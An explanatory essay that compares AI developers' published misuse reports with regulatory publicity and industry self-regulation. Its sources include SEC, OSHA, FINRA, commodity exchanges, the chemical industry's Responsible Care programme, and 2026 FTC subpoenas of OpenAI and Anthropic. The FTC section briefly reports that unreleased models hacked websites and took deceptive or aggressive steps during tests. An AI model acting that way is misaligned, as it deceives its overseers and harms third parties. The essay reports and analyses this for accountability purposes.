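Damage to a listed company's reputation can far exceed the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms that the SEC and the Justice Department pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The firms lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

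Part of that fall only corrects a price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted this correction and the expected legal penalties, and attributed the rest to lost reputation, the expectation that customers, suppliers and investors would offer the firm worse terms. On average, a firm worth $100 million would lose $38 million, of which about $9 million would be the correction, $3 million legal penalties and $25 million lost reputation. The reputational loss was more than seven and a half times the legal penalties.

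The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so any mistake in estimating them changes it. News of a case can also leak out over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of these problems by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011. During those years, British regulators announced each case only once, at its end and together with the fine, and private lawsuits rarely followed. The researchers still found reputational losses nearly nine times the fines.

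These losses occurred only when a firm had harmed people who did business with it, such as customers or investors. When a firm had harmed outsiders, for example through money laundering, its share price did not react to the announcement. Customers have little reason to leave a bank that treats them well. In a VoxEU article on the research, the economists concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders.

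Both teams measured how much firms lose once regulators catch them, which is part of f, the punishment in Becker's formula. They did not measure whether other firms behave better as a result. Managers may also care less than shareholders about a fall in the share price, particularly if they expect to leave before anyone discovers the fraud.

Publicity can even benefit a company when the blame falls on someone else. *When the Watchdog Speaks* (Zhang, Smales and Chan, 2025) examined 415 SEC enforcement press releases that mentioned listed firms. Share prices fell by about 0.8% on average within a week, but generally rose after announcements about insider trading. The researchers suggest that investors took these cases as a sign of effective monitoring, especially when only particular individuals had done wrong. A misuse report also describes wrongdoing by individuals, but the developer, rather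 than a regulator, gets the credit for catching them.

### Publicity without a penalty

A change in SEC policy made it possible to measure the effect of publicity separately from that of punishment. The SEC reviews every listed company's financial reports at least once every three years and sends the company a letter if it has questions. These letters impose no fine. The SEC kept them private until it announced in 2004 that it would publish them all. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019), in *The effect of enforcement transparency*, obtained the earlier letters through freedom-of-information requests and compared what happened after private and public reviews.

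After a public review, share prices responded about 10% more strongly to the company's earnings announcements, which suggests that investors found the figures more informative. Private reviews made no clear difference. The researchers report on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that companies also used fewer discretionary accruals after public reviews and were less likely to correct their accounts later. The effect was stronger in companies whose large, long-term investors follow the accounts closely. These investors, like the unions in Johnson's study, could penalise a company for ignoring the criticism.

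But the SEC also changed its reviews once outsiders could read them. It assigned relatively more supervisors to them, and its letters became shorter and covered fewer topics. Amy Hutton and Susan Shu studied the same policy and concluded that transparency changes how regulators behave, according to Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits*. Better reviews may therefore explain part of the improvement.

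This second effect could matter for AI developers, because a company that expects outsiders to read its findings has a reason to investigate more carefully, even if the people misusing its models never see the report. The SEC committed to publishing every letter, so it could not hide its weakest work. But OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish, so they face much less pressure to investigate carefully the cases they leave out.

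### An unnamed ChatGPT or Claude user

OSHA and the SEC name the firms they accuse. A 2026 OSHA press release, for example, names Horizon Biofuels and describes the violations that preceded a deadly explosion. OpenAI did not name the Poipet scammers, so another scammer who read its report would have no reason to fear public exposure. None of the studies above tested publicity that leaves offenders unnamed, so they offer no direct evidence that it deters.

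Naming offenders is also of little use if they can easily change their names. A factory has an address, a workforce and customers, and will probably still be there at the next inspection. Even Johnson had trouble tracking construction firms, because a contractor's next inspection may be at a different site. A banned ChatGPT user can be even harder to track, since the next account may have a different name, payment card and apparent location. Publishing a nickname such as "Date Bait" damages nobody's reputation unless someone connects it to a real person or business.

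Scammers and hackers also rarely depend on the goodwill of the people who read misuse reports. Their victims have the best reason to punish them, but victims of a romance scam know only a fake profile, and most hacking victims never deal with the hacker. The British finding about outsiders is discouraging here, because even large, named banks lost no market value when the people they had harmed were not their customers. Banks and social media companies can punish a scammer by closing accounts, but they need to know which ones.

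Influence operations are more exposed, because a report can discredit a front such as the International Burke Institute without naming the people behind it. The operators could invent another institute, but they would have to build its credibility from scratch. The French advertising agency that Anthropic named has even more to lose, because its clients can leave. Its competitors may also take notice.

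The SEC studies suggest that occasional cases deter little and that deterrence fades within about two years. Developers report more often than that, and OpenAI, for example, has published at least every few months for most of the time since 2024. But the insider-leakage study found the largest effects when the SEC imposed heavier penalties than before. Developers can do little more than ban accounts, so more frequent reports may simply confirm to misusers that the penalty is mild.

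Repeated publicity also depends on the publisher's willingness to continue. The Trump administration ended OSHA's press-release policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). In early 2025, the journalist Todd Humber reported in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that the agency had issued no press releases since 16 January. In July and August 2026, OSHA was regularly announcing fines again, according to its *News Releases* page. An AI developer could stop publishing misuse reports just as suddenly, even without a change of government.

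Misuse reports also reach the people they might deter less directly than OSHA's press releases did. Local newspapers and trade magazines told managers about a workplace much like their own, and managers in other sectors did not respond. The effect on workplaces 5 to 50 kilometres away was two to three times as large where the local newspaper was smaller and so more likely to print the press releases. OpenAI publishes its reports on its own website, which policymakers and security researchers have more reason to read than the managers of a scam compound do.

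AI developers resemble the employers OSHA regulates much more than banned users do. They are well known, cannot easily change identity, and can lose customers, investors and staff. If a regulator regularly published cases in which a named developer had failed to act on misuse, other developers would have good reason to improve their own enforcement. The developers' current reports instead describe the conduct of users, who have much less to fear from publicity.

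## Does FINRA and exchange discipline deter brokers?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which disciplines American stockbrokers, probably deters some misconduct, mainly because it punishes named people who could lose their careers. The best evidence is that brokers who had allegations removed from their public records went on to attract more allegations than similar brokers whose records stayed intact. But many brokers offend again after punishment, and the research covers these brokers better than it covers the effect of their punishment on anyone else.

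FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them. It replaced an association founded in 1939 when it took over in 2007, and it is supervised by the SEC. When Tuch studied its enforcement, it oversaw about 630,000 people. Its broadest rule requires them to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade", which lets FINRA punish conduct that is unethical but legal.

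### From an investigation to a public record

FINRA's investigations start much as an AI developer's do, with automated surveillance, complaints, tips and referrals from other organisations. According to FINRA's *Enforcement* page, they are confidential and don't always end in punishment. For a minor violation that harmed no customer, FINRA may issue a warning called a Cautionary Action. Its staff can consider the warning in a later case, but it doesn't go on the broker's record. In more serious cases, the broker can settle or go to a hearing. FINRA can impose a fine, a suspension or a bar, which permanently prohibits the broker from associating with any member firm in any capacity. It also orders brokers to repay harmed customers whenever possible.

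Most cases settle before FINRA files a formal complaint, so the public learns of the case and the penalty at the same time. If FINRA drops a case before filing a complaint, the public never learns of it. Brokers who settle usually neither admit nor deny wrongdoing.

FINRA puts its formal disciplinary actions in an online database that goes back to 2005, summarises new ones every month and lists everyone it has barred. Outsiders can therefore count its formal penalties, but not its warnings or abandoned investigations. They can't count an AI developer's penalties from its misuse reports, which contain only the cases the developer chose to describe.

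FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker's employment, licences and disciplinary history. The record stays with brokers when they change firms. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2020) cites an estimate of about 263,000 visitors to the site in one month of 2018. Brokerage firms use the records when hiring, and regulators use them to decide which firms to inspect.

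BrokerCheck lists allegations as well as proven offences. A customer's written complaint can appear there before anyone has verified it, and it may be about the wrong broker. Regulators accept this because the allegations help predict misconduct, even though some are false.

### Eighteen investment bankers

Investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales, have to register with FINRA as brokers. Tuch collected every case that FINRA resolved with a penalty between January 2008 and June 2013. FINRA had sanctioned 4,116 individuals, including 18 investment bankers. Only 10 of the 18 had wronged a client, five of them by misusing a client's confidential information. FINRA sanctioned no banker for advising on a takeover of a public company or on a registered share offering, which is their most important work. American bankers advised on 10,882 mergers and acquisitions in 2012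 alone.

Tuch concludes that FINRA deters investment bankers too little and perhaps not at all. The chance of punishment looked tiny, and the penalties were too mild to make up for it. FINRA barred the bankers who had misused clients' information, but most of the others faced only short suspensions or fines of $5,000 to $20,000. FINRA fined one banker $5,000 and suspended him for 30 days for lying to a prospective client about his experience.

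Bankers also had little reason to overestimate the risk. Between them, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* covered only one of the cases. When FINRA fined JP Morgan for letting three senior bankers work without registering, it called them "MD1", "MD2" and "MD3". At a Senate hearing in 2010, a former head of Goldman Sachs's mortgage department answered questions about the industry's ethical rules by describing Goldman's own standards. Tuch takes this as a sign that the former head didn't know about FINRA's role.

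Tuch acknowledges that nobody knows how much misconduct bankers committed, which weakens his argument. If they rarely broke the rules, 18 sanctions could reflect strong deterrence. FINRA also doesn't disclose how many investment bankers it oversees. They faced sanctions as often as everyone else on its register if there were about 2,750 of them, but a tenth as often if there were 27,500.

Tuch's evidence from the courts is more persuasive than the count. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, had publicly criticised several bankers for misleading or betraying their clients, but none of those bankers had a disciplinary action on their FINRA record. FINRA seems to have overlooked cases it could have found by reading published judgments. Tuch also cites research suggesting that some banks profited from their clients' secrets, although another study found little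 of this.

Misuse reports leave the same gap, because nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected.

### Repeat offenders and their next employers

FINRA's sanctions are only part of the punishment, because employers can read a broker's record. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of its 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences, crimes and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7% had such a record. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, a later summary of the research, puts the share at roughly one in ten among those who regularly work with clients.

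Past offenders were five times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The gap remained when Egan and colleagues compared brokers at the same firm, place and time. The paper gives two figures for the share of offenders who had offended more than once, a quarter and a third.

These numbers don't prove that punishment fails to deter. A broker who has cheated one client is probably more willing than the average broker to cheat another. Punishment could halve that broker's offending and still leave it far above average. Measuring specific deterrence would require comparing punished offenders with similar offenders who escaped punishment.

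The study provides better evidence of how a public record affects a broker's career. About half of those who committed misconduct had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other brokers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. So of every 100 offenders, roughly 50 kept their jobs, 22 found new ones within a year, and about 28 were out of the industry for at least a year.

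Offenders moved to firms that paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. Firms that hired more offenders were also less likely to dismiss brokers for new misconduct. At Oppenheimer & Co., more than one in seven brokers had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

Egan and colleagues suggest that lenient firms survive because some customers don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. A public record does little harm to a broker's career if the next employer tolerates it and clients don't check it. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Johnson's finding that press releases about unsafe workplaces worked best where unions could act on them.

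### When the record disappears

Brokers can ask an arbitrator to remove a customer's allegation from BrokerCheck, a process called expungement. The rules that Honigsberg and Jacob describe allowed this if the allegation was false, clearly mistaken, or about something the broker had no part in. Brokers made 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12% of the allegations by customers and firms. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

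Many of the allegations were probably sound. The researchers could find the settlement amount in only about a quarter of the cases. Among those in which the customer received money, the average payment exceeded $200,000 in every year. Firms sometimes settle weak claims to avoid legal costs, but payments this large suggest that some of the claims had merit.

Expunged allegations also helped predict misconduct. Brokers with a past expungement and nothing else on their record looked clean on BrokerCheck but were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face a new allegation in a given year. This comparison can't establish whether expungement made brokers behave worse, because even a fair system would remove some borderline complaints, and the brokers who received them might well be riskier than colleagues who had never had a complaint.

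To isolate the effect of expungement, Honigsberg and Jacob relied on the randomness in how FINRA assigns arbitrators. In smaller customer disputes, for example, an algorithm randomly draws ten candidates, and each side can strike up to four and ranks the rest. Some arbitrators approve nearly every request and others almost none, so a broker's chances depend partly on the draw. A list that was ten percentage points more lenient raised the broker's chance of expungement by 9 to 14 points. Brokers with lenient and strict lists were otherwise similar, so if the draw affected their later conduct only by changing the outcome of the request, any later difference in conduct came from the expungement.

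Expungement seemed to lead to more allegations. In borderline cases, brokers who won expungement later had allegations in 0.31 more years, on average, than brokers who were denied it. They were also about 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms.

The result supports specific deterrence, because brokers whose records remain face heavier penalties for another offence. FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely but ignores expunged allegations. Winning an expungement may also make brokers overconfident. Those who keep their jobs may also have more opportunities to offend, in which case a remaining record prevents misconduct by keeping brokers out of work rather than by deterring them. The researchers' further tests suggest that this contributed but was not the main cause.

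Some of the increase may reflect brokers learning how to clear their records of complaints that others would have ignored, rather than worse conduct. Repeat expungements account for much of the increase, and brokers who had succeeded once made more requests later. The study gives fairly good evidence that a lasting record restrains brokers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A banned AI user, by contrast, can often get a clean record by opening a new account.

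A public record also can't deter brokers who don't know about it. The researchers called 554 brokers with past misconduct or an expungement. Only 19 agreed to talk, and some hadn't realised that the public could see allegations against them. Nineteen volunteers are too few to represent the industry, but their answers suggest that brokers can easily overlook even their own public records.

### Brokers who refuse to answer

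A bar from the securities industry is FINRA's harshest penalty, and lawyers sometimes call it the industry's equivalent of capital punishment. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) found that almost four-fifths of bars involved an alleged failure to comply with FINRA's requests for information.

Tierney started with 8,833 entries on FINRA's list of barred people, mostly from 1999 to 2023, and searched the attached records for telltale phrases. He excluded almost a third of the entries because they contained only a name and a registration number, so the true share could be somewhat different. He says in one place that over a third of the bars came from "expedited proceedings", FINRA's faster and less formal process, and in another that over half did.

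In an expedited case, FINRA sends a notice to a broker who ignores its request, and the broker has 21 days to comply or ask for a hearing. If the broker does neither, FINRA suspends them, and after three months of inaction the suspension becomes a bar. FINRA relies on this threat because it can't subpoena evidence or go to court to collect its fines. One broker refused two requests to testify on his lawyer's advice, and the SEC upheld his bar, reasoning that FINRA can't regulate people who refuse to cooperate at all.

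The figure may include many brokers who had also done something else wrong. A broker who has stolen from clients may prefer a bar to giving testimony that prosecutors could use. Others may have already left the industry, so a bar has little effect on them and they see no point in replying. Tierney found that the remaining bars mostly followed serious dishonesty, such as fraud or taking clients' money.

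These bars probably encourage other brokers to answer FINRA's questions, which makes misconduct easier to detect. Brokers learn less from them about the penalties for fraud, because FINRA never establishes what many of the barred people did. By contrast, AI developers such as OpenAI can read a scammer's conversations with their chatbots without the scammer's help, but they can't make the scammer explain what happened elsewhere.

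### Exchanges that left manipulation alone

Exchanges also discipline the traders who use them, although many now pay FINRA to bring cases on their behalf. *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation* (2005) sets out the usual case for letting exchanges do this, which is that people who work in a market understand it better than officials do and that the industry bears much of the cost of policing it. Some economists go further and argue that exchanges don't need a law against manipulation because they already have good reason to prevent it.

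Pirrong (1995), in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, disputes this. Pirrong examined the history of ten exchanges before the law prohibited manipulation and found that they took few, if any, measures against it. One kind of manipulation is a corner, in which a trader buys so much of a commodity that others who have promised to deliver it must pay whatever the trader demands.

Exchanges had weaker incentives than the economists supposed. Their members could ignore the losses of traders who would keep using the exchange anyway, and the damage to everyone who relied on its prices. Competition from other exchanges was often too limited to force a change. Members also disagreed about who would gain and lose from new rules. As Pirrong explains in a related paper, such conflicts can stop an exchange from adopting a rule that would make its members richer overall. Members who made money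 from corners, for instance, had reason to oppose a rule against them.

Legal duties did not end market abuse. American law has banned manipulation since the 1920s, and exchanges now have a duty to police it, but Pirrong lists later allegations in the soybean, copper and gold markets. In 1989, sting operations at the Chicago exchanges produced evidence of what Markham (1991), in *The Commodity Exchange Monopoly*, calls a "dangerous symbiotic relationship" among traders who were supposed to be competing.

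Early exchanges seldom tried to stop manipulation, so we can't tell from their history whether discipline would have worked. Pirrong argues that penalties based on the harm done could deter manipulation efficiently. The lesson for AI developers is about their motives. A developer has a strong commercial reason to stop customers from copying its model, because it bears the loss, but a weaker one to stop a romance scam, whose victims may never have been its customers.

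### A bar and an account ban

Both penalties exclude someone from a service or an industry, but a bar is much harder to escape.

| | FINRA bar | AI developer's account ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A registered person, whom FINRA lists by name | An account, whose owner may have used a false name |
| Reach | Every FINRA member firm, in any capacity | The developer's own services |
| Appeal | In disciplinary cases, FINRA's appeal body, then the SEC, then a federal court | The developer itself, with no equivalent of the SEC to review its decision |
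| Cost of return | No legal way back without FINRA's or a reviewing body's permission | Often the price and trouble of opening another account |

The most important difference is the ability to identify people, because the other differences depend on it. FINRA can exclude a person from thousands of firms because each firm can check who is applying for a job. A shared list of banned accounts would help AI developers only if they could link a scammer's new account to the old one.

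A FINRA bar doesn't keep a broker out of all financial work, because FINRA regulates only the brokerage industry, and other regulators oversee insurance agents and many investment advisers. Honigsberg and Jacob traced brokers who had disappeared from BrokerCheck after seeking expungement and found that many still worked in finance. One man who had requested 39 expungements went on to work as an investment adviser until the SEC barred him. An AI user can move even more easily, just by switching to another company's model.

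Appeals slow FINRA's penalties but also protect brokers from mistakes. In disciplinary cases, the SEC can reduce a penalty it finds "excessive or oppressive", although it reviews expedited bars less strictly. A banned AI user has no such protection. A mistaken ban could hurt an honest user, such as a designer who uses a real name and keeps years of work in one account, more than a deserved ban hurts a scammer.

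The comparison also has a more basic limit, because FINRA disciplines its members, while AI developers discipline their customers. A developer that bans a scammer acts more like a brokerage firm closing a client's account than like FINRA. FINRA's counterpart would be a body that disciplined developers, for example for ignoring repeated warnings about a dangerous user.

This difference also affects how strict FINRA and an AI developer can be. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and they can't move to a more lenient association because FINRA is the only one. A developer that bans a customer, however, may lose the business to a rival. Losing a scammer with a cheap subscription hardly matters, but losing a large company that spends millions on the developer's models could matter a great deal.

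## When does industry self-regulation change conduct rather than appearances?

Self-regulation tends to change conduct when firms lose something by breaking the rules, when outsiders can check what the firms do, and when a government is ready to step in. Without these conditions, an industry can win public trust by looking strict. In the 1990s, members of the American chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme cut their pollution no faster than other chemical firms. AI developers' misuse reports have much in common with that programme, because developers choose what to report and no industry body punishes them for ignoring misuse.

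### Just enough policing

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a model of why a self-regulator might police its members weakly. Clients hire agents, such as brokers, to invest for them. An agent whose investment does well can claim that it did badly and keep the difference. Clients can't see the true result, but an investigator can discover it at a cost. The self-regulator decides how often to investigate, and aims to make its members as well off as possible.

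Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, describe two ways clients can keep agents honest. They can punish lying (the "whip"), which works only if someone investigates often enough, or offer a success fee large enough to make honesty worthwhile (the "carrot"). When investigations are rare, clients have to pay higher fees, so even honest agents gain from infrequent investigation.

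In Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, an investment returns either 200 or 20, so an agent who lies about a good result can keep 180. Suppose agents care only about their average payoff and a liar who gets caught loses the whole 180. If nobody investigates, a client must offer a fee of 180 to keep the agent honest. If investigators check 32% of the agents who report a bad result, lying brings in 0.68 × 180 on average, so a fee of about 122 is enough. If they check 67%, the fee falls to about 59. The self-regulator wants high fees, but if they rise too far, clients with better uses for their money will stay away.

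A government can also investigate, although less cheaply, because it knows less about the business. It sees how often the self-regulator investigates and then decides whether to add investigations of its own. Clients bear the cost of these, so some of them leave, which hurts the agents too. The self-regulator can avoid this by investigating exactly as often as the government would have done alone. The main version of the experiment used these payoffs:

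| Share of bad reports the self-regulator investigates | Self-regulator's payoff if the government never investigates | Share the government would choose to add | Self-regulator's payoff after the government responds | Clients' payoff after the government responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 0% | 11 | 13 |

When the government cannot intervene, the self-regulator investigates 32% of bad reports and gets a payoff of 17, while the clients get only 7. When the government can intervene, investigating 32% would give the self-regulator only 10, so it investigates 67% instead. The government then does not intervene, but the threat of intervention nearly doubles the clients' payoff.

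In a laboratory experiment by Van Koten and Ortmann, people playing the self-regulator and the government behaved as DeMarzo and colleagues had predicted. In two of the eight versions, the self-regulator did better by investigating less and leaving some of the work to the government. Because participants could see the payoffs in a table, the experiment shows that people can work out the predicted strategy, but not that real organisations follow it.

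An AI developer polices its customers rather than other developers, but it faces a similar choice about how much to spend on finding misuse, and a government may intervene if it does too little. Weak policing is more tempting for the developer than for the model's self-regulator, because scam victims who were never the developer's customers can't take their business elsewhere. The model's government can also see how often the self-regulator investigates, whereas legislators mostly see the cases a developer publishes. A few striking cases might therefore deter legislators from intervening as effectively as a thorough search for misuse would. An uncommitted developer could publish such cases too, so they would be a poor signal in Spence's sense.

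Self-regulation can even leave customers worse off than no self-regulation. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), clients can hold agents to account through reputation or investigations, which cost more but punish only proven fraud. When the agents set up their own body to investigate, its investigations can displace the reputational penalties, which helps the agents and hurts the clients. Similarly, a business that trusts a developer's misuse reports may stop asking how much abuse the developer tolerates.

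### The chemical industry's promise

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 in response to bad publicity, and required all its members to join. Earlier in the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash examined several such industry codes and found that trade associations adopted them in industries that the public and the government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

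The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

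*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other American chemical firms, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. American law required plants to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the researchers didn't have to rely on what companies told the association. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would usually emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

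The firms that joined tended to be bigger, better known and dirtier than those that didn't. After joining, they improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied largely on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

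The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Firms outside Responsible Care improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to their old pace. One possible explanation is that the program drew critics' attention to non-members. If misuse reports worked the same way, they might put the most pressure on developers that publish none.

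*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier firms chose to join. The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Pollution at members' plants rose by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. This supports King and Lenox's suspicion that membership gave some firms cover to do less.

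Accidents seem to have been different. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found an improvement among members. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

King and Lenox compare chemical firms with fishermen. Overfishing directly hurts the fishermen who share a fishery, so they have good reason to stop it. Pollution hurts chemical firms mainly by damaging their shared reputation, so their association can protect them by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. Scams carried out with an AI model likewise hurt its developer mainly when the public links them to the company.

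### Sanctions and inspectors

American nuclear power companies have a stronger system. Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied their self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute can pass its findings to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had done this twice when King and Lenox wrote, and in one of those cases the commission did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

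The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so its success may not transfer easily. Still, King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason to protect the industry, but they need enough information to judge each firm. They could include regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups.

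In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed what successful programmes have in common. They penalise members who break the agreement, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum in which to revise the rules. Punishing members may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, so effective programmes also draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they agreed to penalise a rival that tolerated misuse.

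Joining a programme must also burden careless firms more than it benefits them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry. A careless firm can therefore benefit from the reputation that others earn without doing the work. Responsible Care addressed part of this problem in 2005, when it began requiring independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The findings on pollution come from the years before that change.

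### Confessing to a regulator

Some voluntary programmes improve conduct. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that reported violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. It concluded that these firms deserved the lighter treatment.

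Firms choose whether to report their own violations, so some of them may have been improving already. An earlier version of the study, by Toffel and Short, also found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records but no such improvement at those with worse records. A voluntary report can therefore be a fairly good sign of future conduct, but only for firms that were already behaving well.

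Regulators also influence whether facilities report their own violations. Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities did so more often after recent enforcement action and when the authorities offered immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because a firm that promises something only to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed, while a promise is less likely to satisfy inspectors who visit regularly. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation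 can't replace ordinary enforcement, partly because firms with poor records were less likely to keep their promises.

Misuse reports differ from these confessions because they describe violations by a developer's customers, not by the developer itself. Their readers also have no power to inspect or fine the developer, while the agency that receives Audit Policy disclosures can inspect and fine the companies that make them.

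### What a developer pays to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic could fairly object to the comparison with Responsible Care. Joining that programme advertised a chemical company's good intentions, whereas Anthropic's misuse reports link Claude to Russian spies and extortion crews, an association no company would choose for its advertising.

Honest reporting can also make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose 100 criminal networks use each of two models. The first developer finds and removes 40 of them and publishes every case, while the second finds and removes five and publishes none. Newspaper readers could learn of 40 networks that used the first model and none that used the second, even though 60 networks still use the first and 95 still use the second. Chemical companies that measured their emissions carefully would have faced the same problem.

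Reports also create legal and commercial risks. They record what the developer knew and sometimes when, which could help a scam victim's lawyers argue that the developer should have acted sooner. A firm wrongly named in a report could sue. Customers with confidential work, such as law firms and hospitals, may also leave once they are reminded that staff can read conversations. A developer that bans the same accounts without publishing a report avoids most of these risks.

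The companies also deserve credit for reporting misuse before anyone required them to. OpenAI says it had no rival's example to follow, so it couldn't be sure how the public would react. Short and Toffel's finding about freely made promises is some reason to take voluntary reporting more seriously than reporting done under threat.

But publishing also benefits developers. It can persuade business customers and officials that the company watches for abuse and can be trusted with powerful models. It can also show what the models can do, since an account of hackers using Claude to break into computer networks is evidence that Claude is good at difficult technical work. And it gives the company influence over policy. A legislator who regularly reads about OpenAI catching foreign propagandists may see less need for a new agency to do it. The self-regulator in DeMarzo and colleagues' model keeps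 the government away in the same way. Reports about Chinese companies copying American models also support the case for protecting American developers.

A report on a foreign propaganda campaign that almost nobody saw carries little risk for the developer, because there are few victims to sue it and it caught the culprits early. A report on a scam that took people's savings, or on propaganda that spread widely, is more embarrassing. OpenAI's reports on the Cambodian scammers and the Russian operation of October 2026 are therefore better evidence of commitment than its June report on two Chinese campaigns. They would be even better evidence if OpenAI had said how long the operators used ChatGPT before it noticed them.

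### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

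Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent the subpoenas on October 14 and that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make senior executives testify. The incidents that had alarmed the government included unreleased models hacking websites and taking deceptive or aggressive steps during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency.

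The investigation shows that the government can demand internal records, which makes the FTC a possible "informed outsider" in King and Lenox's sense. Such demands only gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so the investigation doesn't show that either company broke the law. It also doesn't show that the FTC is checking how well the companies catch scammers or whether their misuse reports are accurate. A developer that expects questions about how its models behave may work harder to control the models without working harder to find abusive customers.

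The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. By then, both companies had been publishing reports of their customers' misconduct for well over a year. A company concerned mainly with its image would disclose its customers' misconduct more readily than its own security incidents, but there are possible innocent explanations for some of the delay. A company may not notice an incident at once, and it may need time to fix a weakness before disclosing it.

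The US government has since made it riskier for developers to stay silent about such incidents. Curi reported that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, had announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. The European Commission can also inspect general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and neither power depends on a developer's willingness to publish.

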